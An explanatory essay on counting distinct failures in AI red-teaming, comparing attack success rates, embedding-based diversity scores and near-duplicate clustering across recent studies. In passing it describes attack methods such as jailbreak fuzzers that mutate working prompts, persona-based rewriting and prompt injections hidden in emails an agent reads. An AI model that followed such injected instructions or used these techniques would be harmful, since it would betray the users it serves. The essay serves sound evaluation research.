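# Counting distinct AI failures: embedding-based diversity, coverage and the problem of near-duplicates

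## What is counted when a study reports the failures it found?

Red teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. People who red-team a system, or who test it with automatically generated inputs, usually publish examples of the failures they found, along with figures for how many there were, how often their attempts worked, how varied the failures were, and how much of the space of possible failures they covered. Most of these figures depend on a decision about when two failures are the same. Researchers often leave that decision to an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that a computer can calculate how similar two texts are.

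Correct counts of the failures two tools find can rank the tools in opposite orders. Suppose each tool makes 2,000 attempts on the same chatbot. Tool A's 1,000 successful attacks exploit 5 underlying weaknesses, while tool B's 200 exploit 40. The raw count, or total number of failures, is five times higher for tool A. So is the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of attempts that succeed, at 50% against 10%. The distinct count, the number of groups left after merging failures that share a weakness, is eight times higher for tool B.

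A developer who has to repair the chatbot needs the distinct count and the list of weaknesses. Tool A found five things to fix and tool B found forty. Further examples of a known weakness are still useful, since a single example seldom shows how far the weakness extends. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suggest a formula for this trade-off in *PROBELLM*, which describes a system for finding questions that language models get wrong. If a collection holds K weaknesses with n_k failures each, its value is the sum of min(n_k, m) over all K, where m is a cap beyond which more examples of one weakness add nothing. With a cap of 5, and failures spread evenly over the weaknesses, tool A's collection has a value of 25 and tool B's has a value of 200. The values are equal at a cap of 40, and above that tool A's is higher. So even the developer's preference for tool B depends on a guess about how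 many examples of one weakness are useful.

An auditor comparing the tools may care more about reliability, in which case ASR is the right figure, provided that both tools worked under the same conditions. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs in which language models tried to break into one vulnerable target. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs. GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded in only 56%, but it took 98 different paths in 100 runs. The study recommends Gemini Flash-Lite for confirming that a vulnerability exists and GPT-4o-mini for finding as many ways in as possible. However, different paths can exploit the same weakness, and on a single fixed target the 98 paths could well involve far fewer weaknesses.

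The raw count of failures is the least informative figure in a safety report because it grows the longer the testing tool runs. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) suggests asking vendors who cite thousands of successful attacks how many were really the same attack. The answer can also matter for defence. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the larger of two attack collections gave the weaker defence in three of four tests.

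### Red teaming and fuzzing

Red teamers write attacks by hand or use an attacker model, a language model that writes the attacks. Many of these attacks are jailbreaks, which try to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming traditionally produced qualitative results, such as an example proving that a system can misbehave in a way nobody had thought of. One example is enough for that purpose, so extra copies of it become a problem only when people use red teaming to produce measurements, as they increasingly do.

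Fuzzing tests a program or model with large numbers of automatically generated or altered inputs. A fuzzer for ordinary software might take a valid image file, change a few bytes, open the result in the program under test, check whether the program crashes, and repeat. Fuzzers for language models alter prompts in much the same way. In a comparison of attack methods on GPT-5.2 in *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most resource-intensive method was a fuzzer, which made 9,705 calls and used 9.44 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Because a fuzzer often makes new inputs by altering ones that have already worked, many of its successes are closely related.

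### What an attack success rate divides by

Wang and colleagues divide the number of successes by the number of attempts, as in the example of tools A and B. Other researchers divide by the number of tasks. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), which studies attacks on code written by a language model, counts a task as a success for the attacker if at least one probe exposes a vulnerability. GPT-5.4 reached an ASR of 20.17% with one probe per task and 40.34% with 10 to 20. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports both kinds of figure. ASR@1 includes only the first attack for each harmful behaviour, while ASR@8 records a success if any of eight attacks works.

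The number of tries allowed per prompt can outweigh other differences between attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a comparison from the time of Llama 2 (2023) in which one method scored 0.89 with 392 tries at each prompt, while its rival scored 0.31 with one. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

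The same arithmetic applies to the invented tools. If their 2,000 attempts consist of 20 tries at each of 100 equally hard harmful requests, tool B's success rate rises from 10% per attempt to 88% per request (1 − 0.9²⁰), and tool A's rises from 50% to practically 100%. The fivefold gap nearly closes, although neither tool has found any new failures.

### Failure cases and failure modes

A failure case is one input and the faulty output it produced. A failure mode is a set of failure cases that share a mechanism or cause. Huang and colleagues add that a failure mode should capture how the model fails rather than what the input is about.

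A tester might find three mistakes in an assistant that answers everyday questions. The tester asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 22:40 and takes three hours, and the assistant replies "25:40". The tester then asks the price of a 30-euro train ticket with a 20% discount, padding the question with details about luggage and the weather, and the assistant replies "10 euros". Finally, the tester asks when a nurse finishes an eight-hour shift that starts at 21:00, padding the question with remarks about a hospital canteen, and the assistant replies "29:00".

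Two of these questions are about trains, but the failures don't group by topic. The assistant does not restart the clock at midnight in the train and nurse questions, and it subtracts a percentage as if it were a sum of money in the ticket question. Anyone who reads the three cases can see this, but nobody reads several thousand, so researchers use embeddings.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

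An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a trained model assigns to a text. Training arranges the vectors so that texts the model treats as similar lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say that a model assigns these vectors:

- "When does the train arrive?" → (3, 4)
- "What time does the train get in?" → (4, 3)
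- "How do I poach an egg?" → (4, −3)

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| |b|)

All three vectors have length 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². For the two train questions, the sum is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For the first train question and the egg, the sum is 3·4 + 4·(−3) = 0, so the similarity is 0. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, which gives 0.04 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Similarity depends only on the vectors' directions, so a text at (6, 8) would have a similarity of exactly 1 to the text at (3, 4), although its vector is twice as long.

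The result is a single similarity score, which doesn't show whether two texts are similar in subject, wording or tone. The researcher's choice of which text to give the model therefore matters a good deal.

### Which text goes into the embedding

A study can count at least four things for any failure case: the prompt, the response, a description of the error, or a description of the attack strategy, which is how the attack makes the system fail, regardless of its topic and wording. The table applies these four options to the assistant's three mistakes. The pairs are what one would expect, not the output of an actual model.

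| Text embedded | Content in the three cases (train, ticket, nurse) | Pair likely to look most alike |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | train journey; train ticket; hospital shift | train and ticket |
| Response | "25:40"; "10 euros"; "29:00" | train and nurse |
| Description of the error | clock runs past midnight; percentage treated as euros; clock runs past midnight | train and nurse |
| Description of the strategy | plain question; irrelevant padding; irrelevant padding | ticket and nurse |

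Merging the closest pair leaves two groups in every row, so a report would give a distinct count of two each time. Readers couldn't tell from that count which cases had been grouped together. The right grouping depends partly on the purpose. Someone repairing the assistant's arithmetic would want the cases grouped by error, while someone studying the effect of padding would want them grouped by strategy.

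Prompts and responses are the easiest texts to collect. Wang and colleagues embed the prompts of successful attacks. Huang and colleagues warn that embeddings of the prompt alone tend to group failures by topic, so they embed the question together with a description of the error. The difficulty with responses is that a wrong answer, such as "10 euros", often reads like a right one.

Descriptions get closer to the cause of a failure, but they have to be written first, usually by another language model. The embedding also misses whatever the description leaves out. The organisers of a competition for industrial AI agents embedded only the short titles of failure modes, and *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that these titles may omit context found in the full descriptions.

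*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) shows how much a count can depend on what is grouped. It embeds the successful requests and the attack tactics separately. In one setting, against Llama-3-70B, the requests formed 14 groups and the tactics formed 9. A more aggressive setting produced more successful attacks, and the requests then formed 24 finer groups, with comparable coverage of the harm categories. A distinct count can therefore rise with the raw count even when the failures reach no new kind of harm.

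Failures can also be grouped with very little weight given to the text. *FailureScope* (2026) groups test tasks mainly by which models fail on them, on the idea that tasks the same models fail probably have something in common. In a permutation test, the groups were more cohesive than chance would produce, but they are not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, a measure of separation with a maximum of 1, is 0.119. The method also needs results from many models on the same tasks, which a red team attacking a single system does not have.

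### Near-duplicates and repeats

A near-duplicate is a failure case whose similarity to another exceeds a stated threshold, say 0.9. A repeat is a failure case that belongs to a failure mode already found, however different its wording. If the tester asks what time the 22:40 train gets in after a three-hour ride, and the assistant says "25:40" again, the new case is both a near-duplicate and a repeat. The case about the nurse's shift is also a repeat of the train question, but comparing prompts is unlikely to flag it.

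Deleting near-duplicates can therefore leave most of the repeats in place. Tool A's makers might cut 1,000 attacks to 300 and report 300 distinct attacks that still cover only five failure modes. He et al. describe the same difficulty in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in emails or other material that an AI agent reads. Two injections can use the same strategy but share almost no words. Comparing their full texts can miss the shared strategy because the similarity depends mostly on task-specific nouns, such as email addresses and account numbers.

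Deleting near-duplicates can also remove distinct failures. Suppose the tester shortens the train journey to one hour and the assistant subtracts the hour, answering "21:40". This is a new failure mode, but the prompt is almost identical to the earlier one, so a filter that compares prompts would discard it. Some failures belong to more than one group, since a single injection can combine several strategies, as He and colleagues note.

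### Diversity, novelty and coverage

A diversity score describes how spread out a set of failure cases is, and it depends only on the cases in that set. Wang and colleagues use the average cosine distance between successful prompts, and interpret a higher value to mean that a method explores a broader range of strategies. But the score measures distance between prompts, and in the table above the cases pair up differently by prompt than by strategy.

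Novelty is the distance of a new failure case from those already found or from a reference collection. Coverage is the share of a predefined list, grid or space that the failures have reached. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores the two separately. Its novelty score measures distance from known seed attacks and public benchmark patterns, and its coverage score is how many of six threat categories the tool found something in. Its discovery rate is the number of unique validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time.

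A tool can easily score high on one of these measures and low on another. If it copies one known attack for each of the six categories, it has full coverage and no novelty. A tool that finds an unknown weakness and rewords it a thousand times produces cases that are all far from the reference collection, but its diversity score stays close to zero.

Coverage also depends on who decides that a category has been reached. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, GPT-5.4, acting as the attacker, targeted 37 weakness types with one probe per task and 100 with 10–20. It assigned the types to its own probes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, whether or not the probes worked. The study therefore calls the figure "proposed attack diversity, not verified vulnerability coverage".

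*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only successes. Its "union coverage" is the share of test prompts on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds, and the paper recommends it to defenders who have to decide what to patch first. But it measures coverage of prompts, so an attack that exploits the same weakness on every prompt would score 100%.

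## How is the diversity of a set of failures calculated?

Two diversity scores can rank the same sets of failures differently. *Be a Multitude to Itself* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares attack methods on word overlap and on distance between embeddings. Prompts from an older method called SAP looked more diverse than a rival's by word overlap (0.55 against 0.65, where lower is more diverse) but less diverse by average embedding distance (0.38 against 0.46, where higher is more diverse).

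Diversity scores with the same name can have different formulas, so a reader needs the formula as well as the name. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) collects 21 embedding-based scores and reports that "Remote-Clique" is a sum of distances in one paper and an average in another. Below, n is the number of failure cases in a set, s_ij is the cosine similarity of cases i and j, and d_ij = 1 − s_ij is their cosine distance.

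### Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU measures shared wording and needs no embeddings. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation for how many of a text's words and word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. *Texygen* (2018), a toolkit for comparing text generators, introduced the idea of scoring every text in a set against all the others:

Self-BLEU(V) = the average, over all texts t in V, of BLEU(t, V without t)

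A higher value means less diversity, so some papers report 1 − Self-BLEU instead.

The two train questions from the previous section, "When does the train arrive?" and "What time does the train get in?", have five and seven words and share three. If we count single words and leave out BLEU's penalty for short texts, their scores are 3/5 and 3/7, which average to a Self-BLEU of about 0.51. By this measure the questions are only half alike, although they mean the same thing. An attacker model that keeps rewording one attack with new vocabulary will look diverse for the same reason. Conversely, attacks on different weaknesses will look alike if they all open with the same long paragraph.

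The score also depends on the length of the word sequences compared. Li and colleagues average over sequences of one to five words. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), in which an attacker model rewrites prompts from the viewpoint of an invented person, counts only single words. Long sequences recur less often than single words, so the same prompts would look more diverse by Li's version. One of Li's methods has a Self-BLEU of 0.39, which is 0.61 after subtraction from 1. The baseline tool in *Persona Teaming* also has 0.61, but this doesn't show that the two sets of prompts are equally diverse.

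### Mean pairwise distance

The most common score based on embeddings is the average distance over all pairs:

mean distance = (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ d_ij, summed over all pairs i < j

The diversity of a set of failures is the average distance between two failures drawn at random from the set. This measure is easy to understand, but very different sets can have the same average.

Mean pairwise distance can be the same for a set with many duplicates and a set with none. Imagine two sets of ten failures, where distance is 1 minus similarity. The grouped set contains two texts repeated five times each, with a similarity of 1 between copies and 0 between the two texts. Each failure is therefore at distance 0 from four others and distance 1 from five, so the mean distance is 5/9. The even set has no repeated text, and every pair has a similarity of 4/9, so its mean distance is also 5/9.

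The average can even be higher for the set with more copies. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, place 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The mean distance is 0.91, the highest possible, when four points sit on each corner, but only 0.71 when the points are spread across the square. A tool optimised for this score would therefore do best by repeating a few extreme attacks.

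Mean distance also has little room to rise once a set is moderately varied, as Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score*. If a large set consists of m unrelated groups of equal size, its mean distance is about 1 − 1/m. A red team that went from 10 failure modes to 100 would raise its score only from 0.90 to 0.99.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

Another option is to find the closest other failure for each case and average only those distances:

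nearest-neighbour distance = (1/n) × Σ min d_ij, where the minimum is over all j other than i

Su and colleagues list it as Chamfer distance. It distinguishes the two sets above, with a value of 0 for the grouped set and 5/9 for the even set.

The sum of nearest-neighbour distances is very sensitive to whether a failure has a copy, but it ignores how many copies there are. Mironov and Prokhorenkova compare two sets of 16 points. In the first, 15 points are identical and the other is a short distance away. In the second, eight different points each occur twice. The sum is 0.1 for the first set and 0 for the second, because every point in the second has a copy at distance 0. A red team that accidentally logged each of its findings twice would also score 0, however varied the findings were.

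### Distance from the seed prompts

Many attack tools start from seed prompts, a fixed list of harmful requests that the tool disguises or rewrites. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, measure how far each attack has moved from its seed, as one minus the average cosine similarity between attack and seed. They report the mean distance among the attacks separately, and the two figures can be far apart:

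| Collection of attacks | Mean distance from seeds | Mean distance among attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 0.908 | 0.652 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.745 | 0.291 |
| AutoRed, medium | 0.887 | 0.797 |
| AutoRed, hard | 0.925 | 0.828 |

Wrapping every seed in the same long template would produce the pattern in the CodeChameleon row, because each attack would be far from its seed but close to the other attacks. Diao and colleagues attribute the low diversity of such methods to templates and fixed patterns. Distance from the seeds measures how much a tool changes its input, so it is a poor measure of the variety of its output. The figure for AutoRed is hard to interpret because AutoRed writes its prompts without seeds.

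Deng and colleagues subtract the seed's embedding from the successful prompt's embedding to get a vector for the change the tool made, then average the straight-line distances between these change vectors. If a tool disguises a request about fraud and a request about weapons in the same way, the two change vectors should be close together even though the topics differ. This score is closer to comparing attack strategies than any of the scores above.

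However, the arithmetic has an awkward consequence. For two successful prompts p₁ and p₂ with seeds s₁ and s₂, the difference between the change vectors is

(p₁ − s₁) − (p₂ − s₂) = (p₁ − p₂) − (s₁ − s₂)

If the tool turns both seeds into the same attack, then p₁ − p₂ is zero and only the distance between the seeds remains. A tool that produced the same attack from a hundred different seeds would get a high score because its seeds varied.

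Their other distance score replaces the seed with the most similar prompt that failed, so the vector represents the small change that made an attack work. Exact copies have the same nearest failed prompt, so their distance is correctly 0. But the score also depends on the failed attacks: when there are few of them, the nearest one is likely to be further away, which lengthens the vectors and can increase the distances between them. Straight-line distances between change vectors are also on a different scale from cosine distances, so the baseline's 1.65 on the seed version cannot be compared with AutoRed's 0.8.

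### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng borrowed their score from ecology, where the diversity of a habitat is an effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten, and a forest where one of the ten dominates has fewer. The Vendi Score does the same for a set of texts without anyone having to sort them into species first. The calculation has three steps:

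1. Write all the similarities into an n × n matrix K, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n.
2. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_n of K/n. They are never negative and they add up to 1. Each one is the share of the set's total weight that lies along one of several mutually perpendicular directions.
3. Calculate the entropy of these shares, which is highest when they are equal, and take its exponential.

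Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i), with 0 ln 0 counted as 0

The score is n if all n texts have a similarity of 0 to each other, and 1 if they are all identical.

In the grouped set, K/10 has two eigenvalues of 1/2 and eight of 0. The entropy is ln 2, so the Vendi Score is 2, the number of groups. In the even set, K/10 has one eigenvalue of 1/2 and nine of 1/18. The entropy is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 18 = ln 6, so the score is 6. The Vendi Score therefore distinguishes two sets with the same mean distance.

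The even set scores 6, but it does not contain six distinct things. Its ten embeddings share one component, which accounts for the similarity of 4/9, and each also has a component of its own. A developer has one failure mode to fix if the shared component comes from the trick that makes the attacks work, but could have ten if it comes from a polite opening sentence. The similarity matrix, and therefore the score, is the same in both cases.

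The even set's score of 6 is also partly a convention. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores with different orders, where higher orders give less weight to small eigenvalues. The grouped set scores 2 at every order. The even set scores 10 at order 0, 6 at order 1 (the original score), 3.6 at order 2 and 2 at infinite order, where only the largest eigenvalue matters. A reported Vendi Score is therefore hard to interpret without its order.

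When K consists of cosine similarities between embeddings of d numbers each, the score also cannot exceed d, because at most d eigenvalues can be above zero. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public embedding model that represents each text as 384 numbers, the score for 5,000 entirely different failures could not exceed 384.

### What copies and rewordings do to the scores

Suppose a red team has found ten failures, each at a distance of 1 from the others. It then pads the set to 1,000 cases without adding any distinct failures. The padded set could contain 100 exact copies of each failure, 100 rewordings of each with a similarity of 0.9 to one another, or 991 copies of one failure and one copy of each of the other nine.

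| Set | Raw count | Mean distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated failures | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 exact copies of each | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 rewordings of each | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 21.8 |
| 991 copies of one, one of each other | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.07 |

With 100 exact copies of each, every case has 99 others at distance 0 and 900 at distance 1, so the mean distance is 900/999, or about 0.90. The raw count has grown a hundredfold, but the mean distance has fallen by only about a tenth. Someone who saw only the 0.90 would have no reason to suspect that 99% of the cases were copies. The nearest-neighbour distance drops to 0. The Vendi Score stays at exactly 10, because merging identical items and adding their weights together does not change it.

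The score of 10 matches the number of distinct failures only because the copies are exact and evenly spread. If the copies are reworded, each group of 100 still has one large eigenvalue, 0.0901, but also 99 tiny ones of 0.0001. Together, the 990 tiny eigenvalues raise the score from 10 to 21.8. At order 2 the score would be 12.3, so a higher order gives some protection against rewording. If the set instead has 991 copies of one failure and one case of each of the other nine, the Vendi Score falls to 1.07. That is a fair description of a set in which nearly every case is the same, but a developer who read it as a count would overlook nine problems.

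### Comparing sets of different sizes

Red teams seldom find the same number of failures, and most diversity scores change with the size of the set. The sum of all pairwise distances is 45 for the ten unrelated failures and 450,000 for the set with 100 exact copies of each. The Vendi Score cannot exceed the number of failures, so a tool that finds 10 failures cannot match the score of one that finds 40 unrelated ones. Nearest-neighbour distance tends to fall as a set grows, because each new failure may be close to an existing one.

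Self-BLEU rises with the number of texts in the set, because each text has more references to match. *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation* (2020) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which each text is a single word. If a word has probability P in each reference text, the chance that it occurs in at least one of R references is 1 − (1 − P)^R. Suppose a generator picks one of 100 words at random. In a set of 10 texts, each text has 9 references, so the expected Self-BLEU is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.09. In a set of 1,000 texts it is practically 1, so the same generator looks very diverse in a small sample and not diverse at all in a large one. Papers have not always given the sample size. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that it isn't clear how many sentences *Texygen* itself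 used.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, had to compare attack methods that found different numbers of failures. They fixed a size k and averaged Self-BLEU over subsets of that size:

Self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾(V) = the average of Self-BLEU(W) over all subsets W of V that contain k texts

There are far too many subsets of size k to score them all, so they drew 100 at random. The common workaround had been to draw just one, which estimates the same quantity with more noise. The method works for any score, as long as k is the same for every set compared and no larger than the smallest set.

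Scoring random subsets also reveals copies that the Vendi Score of the full set does not. Ten cases drawn at random from the set with 100 exact copies of each failure will contain, on average, about 6.5 different failures. The average Vendi Score at k = 10 can therefore be at most about 6.5, compared with 10 for the original ten failures. The nearest-neighbour distance at k = 10 is about 0.39, which is more informative than the 0 for the full set. Mean distance stays at 0.90, since its expected value is the same for random subsets of any size. This stability is an advantage of mean distance and partly justifies its popularity.

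Scoring subsets gives a team no credit for finding more failures. A set of 1,000 unrelated failures and a set of 10 unrelated failures both have a Vendi Score of 10 at k = 10. The corrected score describes a typical handful of failures from each tool, so a reader who wants to know how much each tool found also needs a distinct count.

### Tests of the scores themselves

Su and colleagues tested the scores on data of known diversity. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and changed one thing at a time: the number of topics (variety), how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics (balance), or the number of broader domains the topics came from (disparity). They then measured how well each score ordered the sets, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect ordering. Of the three properties, variety is the closest to a count of distinct items.

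Mean pairwise distance had correlations of at least 0.9 on simulated vectors, but its average on real sentences was roughly half that. Graph Entropy, a score based on how evenly each text's distances to the others are distributed, had the highest average across the three tests on real sentences, at 0.88, compared with 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. They recommend Graph Entropy as the best single choice and nearest-neighbour distance as one of two scores for variety.

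These recommendations may not carry over to red teaming. The benchmark took at most five sentences from any Wikipedia article, so it presumably contains few near-duplicates, while attack collections can be full of them. Nearest-neighbour distance falls to 0 when every case has a copy. Graph Entropy has a worse problem because its formula divides each text's distances by their sum before taking the entropy, so only their proportions matter. Ten failures that are all equally far apart score 10 × ln 9, or about 22, whether the distance between them is 1 or 0.01. Ten light rewordings of one attack could therefore score the same as ten unrelated attacks.

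The results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, reasonable on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and strong on balance but weak on variety with e5-mistral-7b-instruct.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova test scores more theoretically, against three conditions for sets of equal size. A score should rise whenever any distance between items rises, be higher when a non-duplicate replaces a duplicate, and change without jumps. None of the existing scores they examined meets all three conditions. They constructed two that do, but these take impractically long to calculate for all but small sets. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) has since examined a new score for points in Euclidean space against the same conditions.

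The Vendi Score fails the condition on rising distances. In one example, three points lie on a circle, and moving one of them further from both of the others lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. This happens because the Vendi Score with cosine similarity doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite. The moving point was already more than a right angle away from one of the others, so moving it further away brought it closer to that point's opposite. Text embeddings seldom point in opposite directions, so this is probably a smaller problem in practice than the effect of rewordings.

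### What red-teaming papers report

Recent red-teaming papers mostly report word overlap and averages over pairs:

| Paper | Score | Texts scored | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Self-BLEU, one to five words | generated prompts | none |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | mean pairwise cosine distance | generated prompts | Sentence-BERT |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | 1 − Self-BLEU, single words | rewritten prompts | none |
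| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | mean distance between change vectors | successful prompts | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
| Diao and colleagues, 2025 | mean cosine distance from seeds and among attacks | generated prompts | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scores as the 2025 version but tests six target models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of one. Wang and colleagues' score covers only successful prompts. Su's benchmark found mean pairwise distance weak when computed with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the most common embedding model in the table.

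Which texts are scored matters at least as much as the formula. A score over all generated prompts measures the variety of the attempts, whether or not they succeeded. If a tool tries 1,000 very different prompts and succeeds only with 50 versions of the same one, the score will be high even though all 50 successes use versions of one prompt. In the AutoRed comparison, GPTFuzzer's prompts scored 0.652, but only 5.51% of them succeeded against GPT-4o, so almost all the prompts scored were attacks that did not work on that model.

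Li and colleagues also found that a diversity score can improve without better attacks. They tried several ways of modifying prompts they had already generated, including shortening them by cutting them off, keeping only certain keywords or having a model compress them. The shortened prompts had the best diversity scores in the comparison, with a Self-BLEU of 0.30 and a mean distance of 0.55, but the lowest average success rate of any version of the method, at 56% compared with 67% before the changes.

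Diversity scores for the same set of failures can change in opposite directions. In *Persona Teaming*, having the attacker model write as a "historical revisionist" raised the success rate from 11% to 28%. Word diversity fell from 0.61 to 0.51, which suggests more repetition. The distance based on the nearest failed prompt rose from 0.92 to 0.96, which suggests a little less repetition, although the difference is small compared with the reported spread of about 0.15. With 2,000 prompts per condition, there were roughly 220 successful attacks for the baseline and 560 for the revisionist. None of the three diversity scores measures how many different weaknesses those attacks exposed.

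## How does a similarity threshold or a clustering turn failures into a count?

The same five failures can count as one, two, three or five, depending on how an analyst groups them. Suppose their embeddings have length 1 and point at 0°, 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. They might be an attack and four rewordings, each a little further from the original than the last. The cosine similarity is 0.966 for vectors 15° apart, 0.866 for 30°, 0.707 for 45° and 0.5 for 60°.

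| Method | Count at threshold 0.95 | Count at threshold 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy filtering, starting at 0° | 3 | 5 |
| Greedy filtering, starting at 15° | 2 | 5 |
| Linking all similar pairs | 1 | 5 |

At 0.97 no two failures are similar enough to merge, so all three counts are five. At 0.95 each failure is a near-duplicate only of the ones next to it, and the count depends on the method.

### Greedy filtering

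Greedy filtering goes through the failures one at a time. It keeps the first, then compares each later failure with those it has already kept. If the similarity to any of them exceeds the threshold, the filter discards the new failure. The count is the number of failures kept.

With a threshold of 0.95 and a start at 0°, the filter keeps the failures at 0°, 30° and 60° and discards those at 15° and 45°, so the count is three. If 15° comes first instead, the filter keeps only 15° and 45°, and the count is two. The analyst therefore chooses an order as well as a threshold, even if the order is just the one in which the tool found the failures. The filter always keeps a failure that resembles no other, which adds one to the count.

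The order can matter far more in real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions. Suppose an attack has 100 rewordings, each changed in a different way. Every rewording has a similarity of 0.95 to the original but only 0.90 to the other rewordings. At a threshold of 0.93, the count is 1 if the original comes first and 100 if it comes last. The count is also 100 if the original attack did not succeed, because then it isn't among the failures. An analyst can check how much the order matters by running the filter in several random orders and reporting the range.

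### Linking similar pairs

Linking compares every pair of failures and connects those whose similarity exceeds the threshold. All failures that can be reached from one another through these connections form one group, and a failure without connections is a group of one. The order of the failures no longer matters.

The drawback is that groups can form long chains. The failures at 0° and 60° are in the same group at a threshold of 0.95, although their similarity is only 0.5. Linking never gives a higher count than greedy filtering at the same threshold, because the greedy filter keeps at least one failure from every linked group.

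A small share of wrong links can make the count far too low. If 1,000 failures are all distinct but the embedding model wrongly puts 0.1% of their 499,500 pairs above the threshold, there are about 500 false links. If these links are randomly distributed, linking gives a count of roughly 500, and greedy filtering keeps about 690.

Average linkage is a compromise that makes chains less likely. It repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members, and stops when that distance exceeds a cut-off. For the five vectors, a cut-off of 0.05 (a similarity of 0.95) gives three groups. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, the organisers' paper on the industrial-agent competition, used average linkage with a cut-off of 0.35 to merge titles of failure modes. At that cut-off, the five vectors would form a single group.

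### k-means and HDBSCAN

With k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each failure to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its failures, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. A report that k-means found 20 failure modes may therefore only mean that the analyst set k to 20. Analysts can compare several values of k with a measure such as the silhouette score, but the count then depends on the measure.

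K-means assigns every failure to a group, even one that resembles no other. The grouping can also be arbitrary. With k = 2, the failure at 30° fits equally well in either group, so the five vectors can split into two and three or into three and two.

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and does not need the number of groups in advance. It works in four steps:

1. For each failure, measure the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour. This distance is small in a crowded region and large for an isolated failure.
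2. Replace the distance between two failures with the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two distances from step 1. This pushes isolated failures further away from everything else.
3. Link failures at every possible threshold, from the strictest to the loosest, and record which groups form and merge.
4. Ignore groups below a minimum size, and select the groups that survive over the widest range of thresholds.

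The analyst chooses m and the minimum group size. HDBSCAN labels failures outside the selected groups as noise, and studies usually leave these out of the count. A failure mode that the tool has found only once therefore adds nothing, whereas linking would count it as a group of one. This can be a serious loss in security testing, where one unusual failure may be the most important find. With a minimum size of three, the five vectors can't form two groups. By default, the usual software also doesn't accept the whole set as one group, so it would label all five as noise and the count would be zero.

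Both algorithms normally use straight-line distance, but for vectors of length 1 this gives the same ranking of pairs as cosine similarity:

|a − b|² = 2 × (1 − cos(a, b))

*Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) groups sentences from models' reasoning rather than failures. It scales the sentence embeddings to length 1 and clusters them directly with HDBSCAN. *FailureScope* first compresses its embeddings to a few dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together. One of the resulting clusters contained 278 tasks. A further round of clustering split it in two, bringing the total to 25 clusters, so the final count also depends on the decision that this cluster was too big.

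### Novelty thresholds

With a novelty threshold, a failure counts as novel if its similarity to the closest item in a comparison set is below the threshold. The comparison set is either the tool's earlier finds or a bank of known attacks.

If the set contains only the earlier finds that counted as novel, this is greedy filtering in order of discovery. Some tools might instead compare with all earlier finds, including the rejected ones, which can give quite different results. Under that rule, if the five failures arrive in order from 0° to 60°, each is within 15° of the one before, so only the first is novel at a threshold of 0.95. An attack that changes gradually would never count as new, however far it moved from its start.

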